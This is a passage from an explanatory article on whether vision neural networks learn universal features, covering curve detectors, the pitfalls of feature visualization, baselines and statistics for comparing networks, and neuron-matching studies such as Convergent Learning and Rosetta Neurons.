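| Feature visualization | Generate an image that excites the neuron as much as possible | Separating stimuli, but only weakly |
| Dataset examples | Collect photographs that excite the neuron to different degrees | Natural images |
| Synthetic stimuli | Draw curves, lines and corners and vary them systematically | Separating stimuli |
| Joint tuning | Rotate photographs and record which member of the family fires | Separating stimuli, for orientation |
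| Implementation | Read the weights from earlier features | Construction |
| Use | Read the weights to later features | Use |
| Handwritten circuit | Set weights by hand and compare the resulting neuron with the original | Construction |

*Curve Detectors* reports the tests of behavior in detail. It breaks the statement that a neuron detects curves into several claims: that curves themselves cause it to fire, that many kinds of curves do so, and that it has no important second function. It also claims that the neurons in the family should together cover all orientations. Two networks could match on some of these points but not others. For example, both might have neurons for curves at every orientation, but in one network some of those neurons might also respond to car wheels.

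Much of the manual work concerned a single neuron, number 379, which fires in 11 percent of cases in the dataset. Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 images into four categories: curves in roughly the neuron's preferred orientation, imperfect versions of such curves, images without curves, and curves at least 45 degrees off. He did this without seeing how strongly each image activated the neuron. The images came in equal numbers from each band of activation strength, so that rare strong activations were well represented. His labels separated cleanly by activation, and clear curves activated the neuron most strongly.

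But the neuron seldom fires strongly. Most of the time that it fires at all, it fires weakly, and many of the images that make it do so contain no curve that Cammarata had labeled. The team therefore weighted each activation strength $a$ by how often it occurs, $P(a)$, and asked how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average output:

$$E[a] = \sum_a a\,P(a)$$

Curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of this total. The team suspected that the rest came from labeling errors and from noisy images that made the neuron misfire. They traced which earlier neurons had caused it to fire and found faint curves in images that Cammarata had labeled as having none. After looking at so many curves, he had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether the subtle curves were real. The explanation is plausible, but it uses the neuron's own inputs to correct the labels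 that were supposed to test it. A second person who didn't know the hypothesis could have labeled the same images as an independent check. The remaining 45 percent also matters when comparing networks, because two neurons could each get 55 percent of their output from curves and differ in everything else.

Clocks are common among the photographs that excite the neuron most, so drawings are stronger evidence that it responds to curves rather than to objects that contain them. Simple drawings of curves raised the detectors' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. The team also drew angles, to check whether the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation. The neurons responded somewhat when one side of the angle lined up with part of the preferred curve, and more strongly as the team rounded the corner into an arc. A curve detector should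 respond this way, and it would be good to repeat the test on a supposed curve detector in VGG19.

The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. Two curve detectors could therefore respond differently to the same drawing even if they have the same overall preference, so a comparison should average over many small variations.

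A neuron's responses to simple shapes can fit a model well even if other images excite it more. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* found units that closely fit a model of curvature-sensitive neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex, but the best natural images excited these units more than the simple shapes did. Researchers need both kinds of images, because simple shapes separate one property from another and natural images may reveal preferences that researchers didn't think to test.

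In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built a small network by setting its weights by hand. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations much as InceptionV1's did, though they handled colors and textures less well. The algorithm they had read from InceptionV1's weights is therefore enough to produce most of the behavior. Another network with similar responses might still use a different algorithm, since different circuits can respond alike to the same drawings.

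Cammarata and colleagues ran these tests only on curve detectors in InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later used the same drawn curves to test features found by a sparse autoencoder, so the test works on directions as well as single neurons. Running it on candidate neurons or directions in a different network would provide evidence about universality.

### How far to trust feature visualizations

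Feature visualization is the most tempting way to compare networks, because it is easy to see that two generated images both show curves. The argument for it is that everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. In *Curve Detectors*, the generated images showed curves even when the team pushed the method to produce varied results.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a neuron's feature visualization can be unrelated to what the neuron does with photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from generated images with 99.49 percent accuracy. The circuit passes on the response of a feather detector for photographs and that of a donut detector for generated images. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. When they did this throughout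 the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

Their test on an unaltered InceptionV1 is more relevant, because nobody has a reason to plant such a circuit just to mislead a study of universality. They generated an image for each category in the last layer and compared the activity it caused in earlier layers with the activity caused by photographs of the same category. They scaled similarity so that photographs of different categories score 0 and photographs of the same category score 1. For the first two thirds of the layers, the generated images scored close to 0, which means the activity from a generated cat was about as similar to the activity from cat photographs as the activity from airplane photographs was.

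This counts against relying on visualizations of deep features, such as dog heads. The implications for curve detectors are less clear, since only a few layers separate them from the pixels, so there are fewer unusual paths through which a generated image could activate them.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which images excite a unit most and least does not guarantee correct predictions about its responses to other images. In general, it is not even enough to predict whether the response to a new image will be nearer the unit's maximum or its minimum. The proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every network, but a particular neuron may be more predictable. Neuron 379 seems to be, because its activation declines gradually as curves become less perfect, but the team studying it had to examine hundreds of photographs to establish this.

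Visualizations carry some information about what a neuron responds to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people reference images for a neuron in InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. People chose correctly 82 percent of the time when the reference images were generated and 92 percent of the time when they were photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Experts did no better than lay participants.

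Even a score of 92 percent would not show that a detector responds to fur rather than dogs. Suppose someone wrongly concludes that the fur detector in the invented example detects dogs. The dog detector also fires on 480 of the 600 patches that activate the fur detector, so this person would choose correctly in 80 percent of trials. Guessing would get half of the rest right, for a total of 90 percent. A description that predicts strong responses is useful, but a rival description may be almost as useful.

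Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) similarly argues for forming a hypothesis from images that consistently excite a neuron, then testing it by intervening on the neuron. Similar visualizations of neurons in two networks are a good reason to test the pair further, but different visualizations are weak evidence that one network lacks the feature.

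### Setting up the comparison

A researcher who looks through hundreds of neurons for curve detectors will probably find something that looks like one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that researchers who inspect images by eye may cherry-pick, even unintentionally, and see what they expect. They recommend stating a hypothesis clearly enough that a particular result would refute it.

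For curve detectors, the hypothesis might be that some layer in the first half of a network contains at least eight neurons that respond at least twice as strongly to drawn curves as to straight lines or corners, and that together these neurons cover all orientations. The thresholds are arbitrary, but they would prevent the researcher from relaxing the standard when a network gives a disappointing result. They would also settle borderline cases, such as the neuron for the tops of cups, in the same way for every network.

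The networks should differ in only one respect at a time. AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 differ in design, depth, training procedure and random seed, so if one has a feature that the other lacks, we can't tell which difference is responsible. A better series starts with several seeds of one network, then changes the architecture while keeping the training images and objective fixed, and then changes the images. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) compares networks trained on different tasks with the same kinds of images. It finds that networks trained on the same task are generally more similar than those trained on different tasks, but how similar depends on the task. Two networks trained to recognize textures are much less similar than two trained to recognize shapes, so a study of shape alone would have overestimated how well networks agree in general.

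A result can also depend on the dataset. Klabunde and colleagues confirmed that networks trained on ImageNet become more similar as training makes them more resistant to tiny changes in the image. When they used a 100-category subset of ImageNet, or CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, most of their similarity measures no longer showed a clear trend on ordinary images.

Even two copies of the same network can differ. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that small errors in one type of layer significantly changed the behavior of a version of InceptionV1 converted to another software library. Anyone comparing published networks should first check that each one reproduces the original's outputs.

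### Null baselines and stability ceilings

A similarity score of 0.6 means little on its own. It could be close to what the method gives for unrelated networks, or close to the best it can give. Researchers therefore need a *null baseline*, the score when the networks share nothing learned, and a *stability ceiling*, the score when they rerun the method on the same network. If these are $s_0$ and $s_1$, a raw score $s$ can be placed between them:

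$$s' = \frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

In a hypothetical example, a raw score of 0.6 is rescaled to 0.5 if the baseline is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.7, but to about 0.92 if the baseline is 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.65.

Researchers learned the value of null baselines from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly led a network to its answer. Leavitt and Morcos report that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's learned weights with random ones, many methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and had looked convincing because people find edges meaningful regardless of what the network has learned.

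*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, a study of 162 models, uses both limits. Its dimensions contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated ones look somewhat similar. To correct for this, the study shuffles the order of the images in one model and measures how much similarity remains. Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored near the bottom of the corrected scale. The highest-scoring dimension reaches 64 percent of the median ceiling, so even the most widely shared dimensions recur less reliably across models than a typical dimension does when the method is rerun on one model.

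A baseline with shuffled images measures how much similarity arises when the images don't correspond. A baseline with untrained networks measures how much comes from the architecture. This amount is not always negligible, since *What shapes feature representations?* found some similarity between untrained and trained networks. Neither baseline helps distinguish a fur detector from a dog detector, because both result from training and respond to the same photographs. To address this, a researcher could measure the correlation between the two detectors within a single network that contains both. If they correlate at 0.87, then a correlation of 0.87 between neurons in two networks doesn't show that those neurons detect the same thing.

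The baseline also has to account for how many neurons were searched. If an unrelated neuron has a 1 percent chance of passing as a curve detector, a researcher who examines 500 such neurons has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. A family of curve detectors is harder to find by accident, because several neurons have to pass and their preferred orientations have to be spread around the circle. To estimate the risk of false matches when people judge by eye, researchers could mix in neurons from untrained networks, hide where each neuron came from, and count how many of the untrained neurons the judges label as curve detectors.

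The stability ceiling matters most for methods that involve chance, such as training a sparse autoencoder. If two autoencoders trained on the same network agree on only 60 percent of their features, then 55 percent agreement between two networks is close to the most we could expect. But a low ceiling also calls for caution, because features that change from one run to the next may reflect the method's random choices as much as the network.

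### How many networks, and which ones

*Zoom In* shows curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks out of four. Suppose for the moment that these networks were a random sample from some larger population, such as all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. If a share $p$ of the population has the feature, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen networks all have it is $p^n$. The lowest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one at which such an unbroken run would happen one time in twenty:

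$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a feature is found in all four networks examined, the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence limit on the share of networks that have it is 47 percent. The result is therefore compatible with the feature being missing from half of all networks. Finding it in 20 out of 20 networks would raise the limit to 86 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take 59 out of 59.

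The figure in *Zoom In* supports even less than this calculation suggests. The team already knew both families from InceptionV1, so that network cannot count as a test. The other three networks all had them, which gives a lower limit of 37 percent. Those three were not a random sample, since all were well-known convolutional classifiers. Olah and colleagues also mention finding the features in further models, but nobody can calculate a limit from that without knowing how many models they examined.

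Networks that share training images or a design are not independent draws. Suppose twenty networks come from four designs, each trained with five seeds. If the design determines whether a feature forms, each design counts only once, so finding the feature in all twenty networks supports the same 47 percent as finding it in four. It is still good evidence that the feature forms even when the seed changes. The sample has to vary in whatever respect the claim of universality covers, so twenty convolutional networks provide little evidence about vision transformers.

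Researchers also have to report the networks that lack a feature. If a feature appears in 19 networks out of 20 instead of all 20, the lower limit on the share of networks that have it falls from 86 to 78 percent. If a researcher examines ten networks but publishes pictures only from the four that have the feature, readers will assume a lower limit of 47 percent when the correct figure is 15 percent. Reports of absence are also the most useful results for working out what causes a feature to form.

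Showing that a network lacks a feature is harder than showing that it has one, because superposition can spread a feature across many neurons, where a search of single neurons may miss it. Researchers can test the search on a network known to have the feature in this spread-out form. If the search misses it there too, failing to find it in another network is only weak evidence that it is absent.

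### What share of a network the shared features cover

A feature could occur in every network and still account for very little of what any of them does. InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in mixed3b and fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a. Together they make up about 0.25 percent of the roughly 10,000 neurons that Distill gives for the network, and 2.4 percent of the 1,056 neurons in its first five layers, so even if both families were universal, nearly all of the network's neurons would be unaccounted for.

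To measure how much two networks have in common, researchers should take a random sample of one network's features and look for a counterpart to each in the other. Starting from well-known features gives a biased answer, because features become well known partly by being easy to recognize in several networks.

The percentage of features that two networks share can depend on which network's features are counted. If a small network has 200 features, a large one has 1,000, and 150 are common to both, then 75 percent of the small network's features are shared but only 15 percent of the large one's. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* reports an asymmetry of this kind between networks trained to resist tiny changes to their input images and ordinary networks.

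A count of features also treats them all as equally important. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* found no sign that shared features matter more than the rest. How consistently a dimension recurred across models had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much it contributed to the model's own pattern of similarities between images. That contribution is a measure of representation rather than behavior. To test the effect on behavior, a researcher could remove the shared features from a network and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing an equal number of unshared ones.

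### Requirements for a comparison

1. Define the feature, the degree of sameness and the result that would refute the claim before examining the second network.
2. Test candidates on images that separate the feature from others that usually occur with it.
3. Change one factor at a time among seed, architecture, training images and objective.
4. Report a null baseline that includes the search for the best match, and a stability ceiling.
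5. Report every network examined, including those where the feature was not found, and how many of them are independent.
6. Measure what share of each network the shared features cover.

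## Matching single neurons between networks

Researchers can estimate how much two networks have in common by looking for each neuron's closest counterpart in the other network. Li, Yosinski and colleagues did this in *Convergent Learning* (2015), five years before *Zoom In*, and called their work a first attempt at the question.

The study used four networks with a slightly modified AlexNet design, all trained on ImageNet. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracy on new images was almost the same, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. The study therefore tests the narrowest claim of universality, that networks with the same design and training data learn the same features.

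### Pairing neurons by correlation

Li and colleagues ran the ImageNet validation images through two networks and recorded the activation of every neuron at every position. For neuron $i$ of one network and neuron $j$ in the same layer of the other, they computed the correlation

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i-\mu_i)(y_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the activations, $\mu$ is a neuron's average activation, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all images and positions. Dividing by the standard deviations allows a neuron with large activations to match one with small activations, as long as the two rise and fall together.

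The first layer has 96 neurons, so the result is a grid of 9,216 correlations. Li and colleagues paired neurons from this grid in two ways, which an invented example with three neurons per layer can illustrate:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

*Semi-matching* pairs each neuron in network A with the neuron in network B that it correlates with most. It pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B2, leaving B3 unmatched. The average correlation is 0.8. In *one-to-one matching*, no two neurons can have the same partner, and an algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total correlation. It pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B2, so A2 is paired with B3, even though B1 is a close counterpart to A2. A2 and B3 have a correlation of only 0.2, which lowers the average to 0.6.

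In the real networks too, both methods chose the same partner for most neurons, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that networks have different numbers of neurons for the same feature. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching gives the sixth an almost unrelated partner.

The best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. On average, agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. The share of neurons without any partner above 0.5 shows how quickly it declines. The last column below is calculated from these shares and the sizes of the layers:

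| Layer | Neurons | No partner above 0.5 | Neurons with a partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | about 80 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | about 161 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | about 142 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | about 31 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | about 64 |

About 478 of the 1,376 convolutional neurons (35 percent) have a partner. This is low for two networks with the same design, images and objective.

It is hard to say whether 35 percent is too high or too low as an estimate of shared features. A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since one neuron then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. The invented fur and dog detectors, with a correlation of 0.87, would pass easily. The test is strict in other ways. Li and colleagues compared neurons only within the same layer, so a feature that forms in the third layer of one network and the fourth layer of the other would count as unmatched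 in both. They also looked only for matches between single neurons, which can miss features in superposition.

The choice of correlation as the measure seems to matter little. The team repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much one neuron's activation reveals about the other's, even when the relationship isn't linear. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

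### Shared subspaces

A neuron with no counterpart in the other network may still be a mixture of that network's neurons. Suppose it is the sum of four uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. Its correlation with each of them is only $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$, but the four together predict it perfectly. In that case the two networks represent the same information in different coordinates.

Li and colleagues tested for this by predicting each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other. They added a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, so that each prediction uses as few neurons as possible. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons gave a fairly good prediction, and in the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons did almost as well as a sum without the penalty.

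Li and colleagues then grouped the neurons by how well they predict one another and found small groups containing neurons from both networks, such as one with four first-layer neurons from each. The two sets of four span about the same *subspace*, the set of all signals that a weighted sum of the neurons can produce, but the individual neurons differ. They concluded that networks share subspaces but not the particular neurons that span them.

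For a catalogue of features, this suggests that some entries should be small groups of directions instead of single neurons. But the evidence comes from the first two layers. In the third, fourth and fifth, the predictions were poor even when the sum could use every neuron. In the fourth layer, the lowest error was 0.423, compared with 0.488 when a strong penalty left almost no neurons in the sum. Li and colleagues did not fully understand why the predictions were poor, and said the fitting procedure might be the cause.

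Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, examined subspaces in VGG and ResNet networks, again comparing networks that differed only in their seed. They list the activations of neuron $x$ over many images as a vector $\mathbf{z}_x$. A set of neurons $X$ in one network matches a set $Y$ in the other if a weighted sum of neurons in $Y$ can reproduce every neuron in $X$ to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, and the reverse also holds:

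$$\mathrm{dist}\big(\mathbf{z}_x,\ \mathrm{span}(\mathbf{z}_Y)\big) \le \epsilon\,|\mathbf{z}_x| \ \text{ for all } x \in X, \qquad \mathrm{dist}\big(\mathbf{z}_y,\ \mathrm{span}(\mathbf{z}_X)\big) \le \epsilon\,|\mathbf{z}_y| \ \text{ for all } y \in Y$$

The reason for this definition is that the next layer receives only weighted sums of the neurons' outputs. If two sets of neurons can produce the same sums, the next layer can get the same information from either set.

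To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers and removes every neuron that the other layer cannot reproduce. It then checks the remaining neurons again, since reproducing them may have depended on a neuron that was just removed. It stops when a check finds no more neurons to remove. The similarity score is the share of neurons left.

The score was very low for most convolutional layers and close to zero in the deep networks. Layers near the input and the output sometimes scored higher. Wang and colleagues did not count this as evidence that the networks had learned the same features, because both networks receive the same images and have to produce nearly the same answers. Even in those layers, they found very few small matches, such as one neuron paired with one neuron. They also found some similarity between two untrained networks, so a small positive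 score does not necessarily result from training.

Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks really learn different representations or whether subspace matching is the wrong way to compare them. There are two reasons to suspect the method. At a tolerance of 0.5, the other network has to account for three quarters of a neuron's squared activation, whereas a correlation of 0.5 requires it to account for only a quarter of the variation. The removals can also cascade. When a few neurons that exist in only one network drop out, the neurons whose reconstruction depended on them drop out too, and so on. Two layers that have a lot in common could lose most of their neurons this way.

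The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues found shared subspaces in early layers but could not find them in later ones. Wang and colleagues used a stricter test and found little sharing in most layers. Neither study gives much reason to expect a one-to-one correspondence between neurons in deep layers.

Later comparisons are somewhat more favorable. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reviews recent large studies of vision networks that used one-to-one matching and soft matching, which lets a neuron divide its match among several partners. The scores were well above chance, though such scores can still be far from a full match. Early layers matched early layers, and late layers matched late ones.

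A 2025 survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, cites a 2018 finding that networks that do well on new images are more alike across seeds than networks that overfit, or do well only on their training images. If so, some differences between seeds come from what each network has memorized.

### Rosetta neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) addressed a much wider claim by comparing eight networks that differ in architecture and objective. Five recognize images: three ResNet50s, trained with labels, DINO and CLIP respectively; a vision transformer trained with DINO; and MAE, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden patches of an image. The other three, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, are generators, which turn random numbers into images.

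A generator has neurons too, and their activity also forms a map over the image. This makes it possible to compare a neuron that helps draw a dog's nose with one that fires when a network sees a dog's nose. The method has five steps:

1. Generate 1,600 images, record the activation map of every neuron in the generator, and then show the images to a recognition network and record its maps.
2. Enlarge the smaller maps so that all have the same size, and compute the correlation of every generator neuron with every recognition neuron, in all layers, over all images and positions.
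3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five nearest neighbors, meaning the five neurons with which it correlates most.
4. Repeat this for the other recognition networks, and keep the generator neurons that have a partner in every one of them.
5. Group generator neurons that are near-duplicates of one another, and call each group a concept.

Requiring two neurons to be among each other's nearest neighbors avoids forced pairs. In the invented grid, with one nearest neighbor allowed instead of five, A1 matches B1 and A3 matches B2. A2's nearest neighbor is also B1, but B1's is A1, so A2 and B3 stay unmatched instead of being paired with a correlation of only 0.2. Comparing all layers also allows a feature to be matched when it sits at different depths in different networks.

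About 50 concepts typically emerged. For pictures of the tench, a fish that people often hold up in photographs, they included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and contours, shading and skin tone. None of the recognition networks needed a "shirt" label to develop a neuron for shirts, and several were trained without any labels. Finding such neurons in such different networks is stronger evidence for universality than the results from the four convolutional classifiers in *Zoom In*.

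The paper presents separate dictionaries of concepts for single ImageNet categories and for collections of cats or horses, so the figure of 50 does not refer to features that cover vision as a whole. A concept also has to appear in a generator and all the recognition networks at once, so the figure is not an estimate of what two networks share.

### What a correlated pair leaves open

Mutual matching sets no minimum correlation. The highest number in a grid is always the highest in its row and in its column, so the method returns at least one pair for any two networks, whatever they have learned. The number of accidental pairs could be large. If the correlations in a grid of $n$ by $n$ neurons were independent random numbers, each entry would be the highest in both its row and its column with probability $1/(2n-1)$. The expected number of pairs would then be

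$$\frac{n^2}{2n-1} \approx \frac{n}{2}$$

so about half of all neurons would find a partner by accident. Real correlations are not independent, but this shows why a count of mutual pairs needs a null baseline. The 2023 paper does not report one.

A high correlation also doesn't show what the two neurons detect, as with fur and dogs. *Rosetta Neurons* warns of spurious correlations and gives the example of a concept that looks like a detector for dogs' tongues. In one image the dog's mouth hides its tongue, but the neurons in StyleGAN-XL and the DINO-trained ResNet50 are still active where the tongue would usually be.

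This example supports the match between the two neurons but casts doubt on the label "tongue". Two neurons that make the same unexpected error have more in common than two that agree only on easy cases. These two may both detect the lower part of a dog's muzzle, or the surroundings in which a tongue usually appears. A catalogue that listed them under "tongue" would misidentify a feature that the networks do share.

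A generator provides a partial check. The researchers searched for random inputs that make the generator produce a chosen activation map, then looked at what the resulting images had in common. Photographs had suggested that one pair of neurons responded to hats, but the generated images showed that the pair responded to the color red. When they searched for an image in which another neuron was less active, the beer disappeared from a glass. Both tests go beyond correlation on a fixed set of images, but a generator can produce only images like those it learned from, so it will rarely draw a furless dog if such dogs are rare in its training images.

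### Shared neurons in larger networks

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied what happens to shared neurons as networks grow. The vision networks in the study are transformers with 80 million to 5 billion weights and about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. Three families recognize images. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were trained much like CLIP and DINO, and Pixio was trained to fill in hidden patches, as MAE was. The networks that generate images are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture. They do this in one step, unlike the many-step diffusion models on which the 2023 method had failed.

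Dravid and colleagues paired each recognition network with a generator of about the same size, used 50,000 images, and kept only neurons that were each other's single nearest neighbor. The number of shared neurons $R$ grew with the number of neurons $N$ as a power law:

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

An exponent below 1 means that larger networks have more shared neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of the network. The largest networks have about 15 times as many neurons as the smallest. At an exponent of 0.6, they have $15^{0.6} \approx 5.1$ times as many shared neurons, so the fraction of neurons that are shared falls to $5.1/15$, or about a third, of its value in the smallest networks. It falls to about a quarter of that value at an exponent of 0.5, and to a little under half at 0.7.

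Dravid and colleagues plot the counts but do not state what percentage of neurons is shared at any size, and it cannot be calculated from the exponent alone. Suppose that a network with 40,000 neurons shares 10 percent of them. One with 600,000 neurons would then share about 20,300, or 3.4 percent, and the number of unshared neurons would rise from 36,000 to nearly 580,000. A catalogue of shared neurons would therefore cover a greater number of neurons in the larger network, but it would also leave out many more.

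The power law fits the data closely, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit), but each curve has few points. The curves that involve DINOv2 include only three network sizes, and a straight line will often fit three rising points well. On the longer curves, the two largest generators come from different families than the smaller ones, so size is not the only thing that varies. The exponents are similar for three objectives, and for neurons shared by three networks instead of two, which is better evidence than the fit of any one curve.

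The study includes the null baselines that were missing in 2023. In untrained networks, the method found few pairs, and their number did not rise systematically with size. Shuffling one trained network's activations, so that they no longer matched the other's by image and position, left only about 20 to 100 pairs. Independent random correlations would pair half of all neurons. The number is far lower here, presumably because neurons within a network are correlated and a few become the nearest neighbor of many others. Accidental pairs therefore cannot explain why the number of pairs grows with size.

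Some matches between neurons depend on the choice of images, but most do not. Matching OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with generated images yielded 93 percent as many pairs as matching them with real photographs. About 80 percent of all the pairs found with either set of images were found with both. These figures imply that about 86 of every 100 pairs found with photographs recur with generated images.

### Why the share might fall

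Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model of how a network divides its limited capacity among features. Their model assumes that networks trained on similar images face the same long list of features, ranked by how much each one helps to reduce errors. The importance of the feature at rank $r$ falls off as

$$w_r \propto r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

Because of superposition, most features have to share neurons. In the model, each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, measured at the neuron that carries the feature most cleanly. The score is the variation in that neuron that comes from the feature, divided by the variation that comes from everything else. For example, curves score higher if some neuron responds almost entirely to curves than if even the best neuron mixes them with many other things.

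Isolating a feature makes it easier to read, but with diminishing returns, and the total amount of isolation available grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The best allocation therefore solves

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0}\ \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. At the best allocation, a little more isolation must bring the same benefit whichever isolated feature receives it, since otherwise moving some from one feature to another would help. That benefit is $w_r/(1+s_r)$, and setting it equal for all of them gives

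$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \ \text{ for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \ \text{ for } r \ge r_0$$

Here $r_0$ is the rank beyond which features are not isolated at all. For large networks, both $r_0$ and the number of features isolated well enough to match across networks grow in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$, so the exponent $\alpha$ is $1/\beta$.

With $\beta = 2$ and $r_0 = 100$, the feature at rank 10 has an isolation score of 99, the feature at rank 50 has a score of 3, and features beyond rank 100 have none. If a neuron needs a score of at least 3 to be recognizable in another network, 50 features qualify. A network with about four times as many neurons has $r_0 = 200$. Twice as many features then qualify, 100 in total, but their neurons make up half as large a fraction of the network. The feature at rank 50 also has a cleaner neuron, with a score of 15 instead of 3.

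The model also connects isolation to correlation. If both networks isolate a feature with score $s$ and the rest of each neuron's activity is unrelated, the two neurons correlate at

$$\frac{s}{1+s}$$

which is 0.75 for a score of 3 and 0.5 for a score of 1. On this account, the threshold of 0.5 in the 2015 study would pick out neurons in which a single shared feature accounts for at least half of the variation. The 92 percent of fourth-layer neurons that fell below it could still carry features that the other network has, mixed together differently.

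The exponent is weak evidence for the model, because Dravid and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ independently. Any exponent below 1 corresponds to some value of $\beta$, and the observed exponents correspond to values from about 1.4 to 2. Their simulations recovered the predicted exponents, which shows that the matching procedure works as expected if the assumptions hold.

A better test is the model's other prediction, that shared neurons become more selective as networks grow while the rest become less selective. To measure selectivity, the researchers gave GPT-5.4, a language model that can also process images, the 20 images that most excite a neuron, with heatmaps of where it fires. They then asked whether a single visual feature explained all 20. In larger versions of OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, GPT-5.4 answered yes for a higher percentage of shared neurons and a lower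 percentage of the others.

The judgments are only moderately reliable. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 which of ten new images would excite a neuron, it was right 79 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Five of the images came from the neuron's strongest activations and five from the weaker half of its range, so the task did not require distinguishing closely related features, such as fur and dogs. Consistent errors in making such distinctions would affect the absolute percentages more than the opposite trends.

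A stricter test of selectivity exists only for language models. Dravid and colleagues took one shared neuron that seemed to respond to JavaScript and used its activity to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in six programming languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its selection scored 0.98. An unshared neuron that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. This is one hand-picked case, but the neuron's description held up against labels that weren't used to choose it. Vision researchers could run the same kind of test with labeled object parts.

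The model assumes that all the networks have the same features and explains why most of their neurons still don't match. This limits its use as evidence about universality, because the same counts would arise if many unmatched neurons carried features that only one network has. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers first have to separate the mixed features, which dictionaries of features are designed to do.

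The study also leaves open whether a table of features would keep its existing entries as networks grow. Dravid and colleagues compared networks of about equal size, so their results do not show that the shared neurons of a small network reappear in a large one. In language models, the shared neurons of larger networks respond more often to specialized text such as code and mathematics, which is consistent with a list that starts with common features and extends to rarer ones. Dravid and colleagues did not run the corresponding analysis on vision models.

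One family, DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, did not follow the power law, and its number of shared neurons does not rise steadily with network size. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps the network's intermediate representations similar to what they were earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged among neurons. If they are right, a change in the training procedure can make neurons stop matching even when the features are still there.

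### Recurring filter shapes

All these comparisons depend on which images researchers show the networks. Comparing weights directly would avoid this, but in most convolutional layers a filter has weights for every neuron in the layer below, and the order of those neurons is arbitrary. *Depthwise* filters, used in networks such as MobileNet and ConvNeXt, are an exception. Each one takes input from only one neuron in the layer below, and a separate step then mixes the results. A depthwise filter is therefore a single small square of weights, which researchers can compare directly with one from any other network.

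According to *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025), Babaiee and colleagues sorted millions of these filters from all layers of trained networks with a clustering algorithm. The filters fell into a few classes that resemble a Gaussian, a bell-shaped bump, and its derivatives:

$$g(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x^2}, \qquad \dots$$

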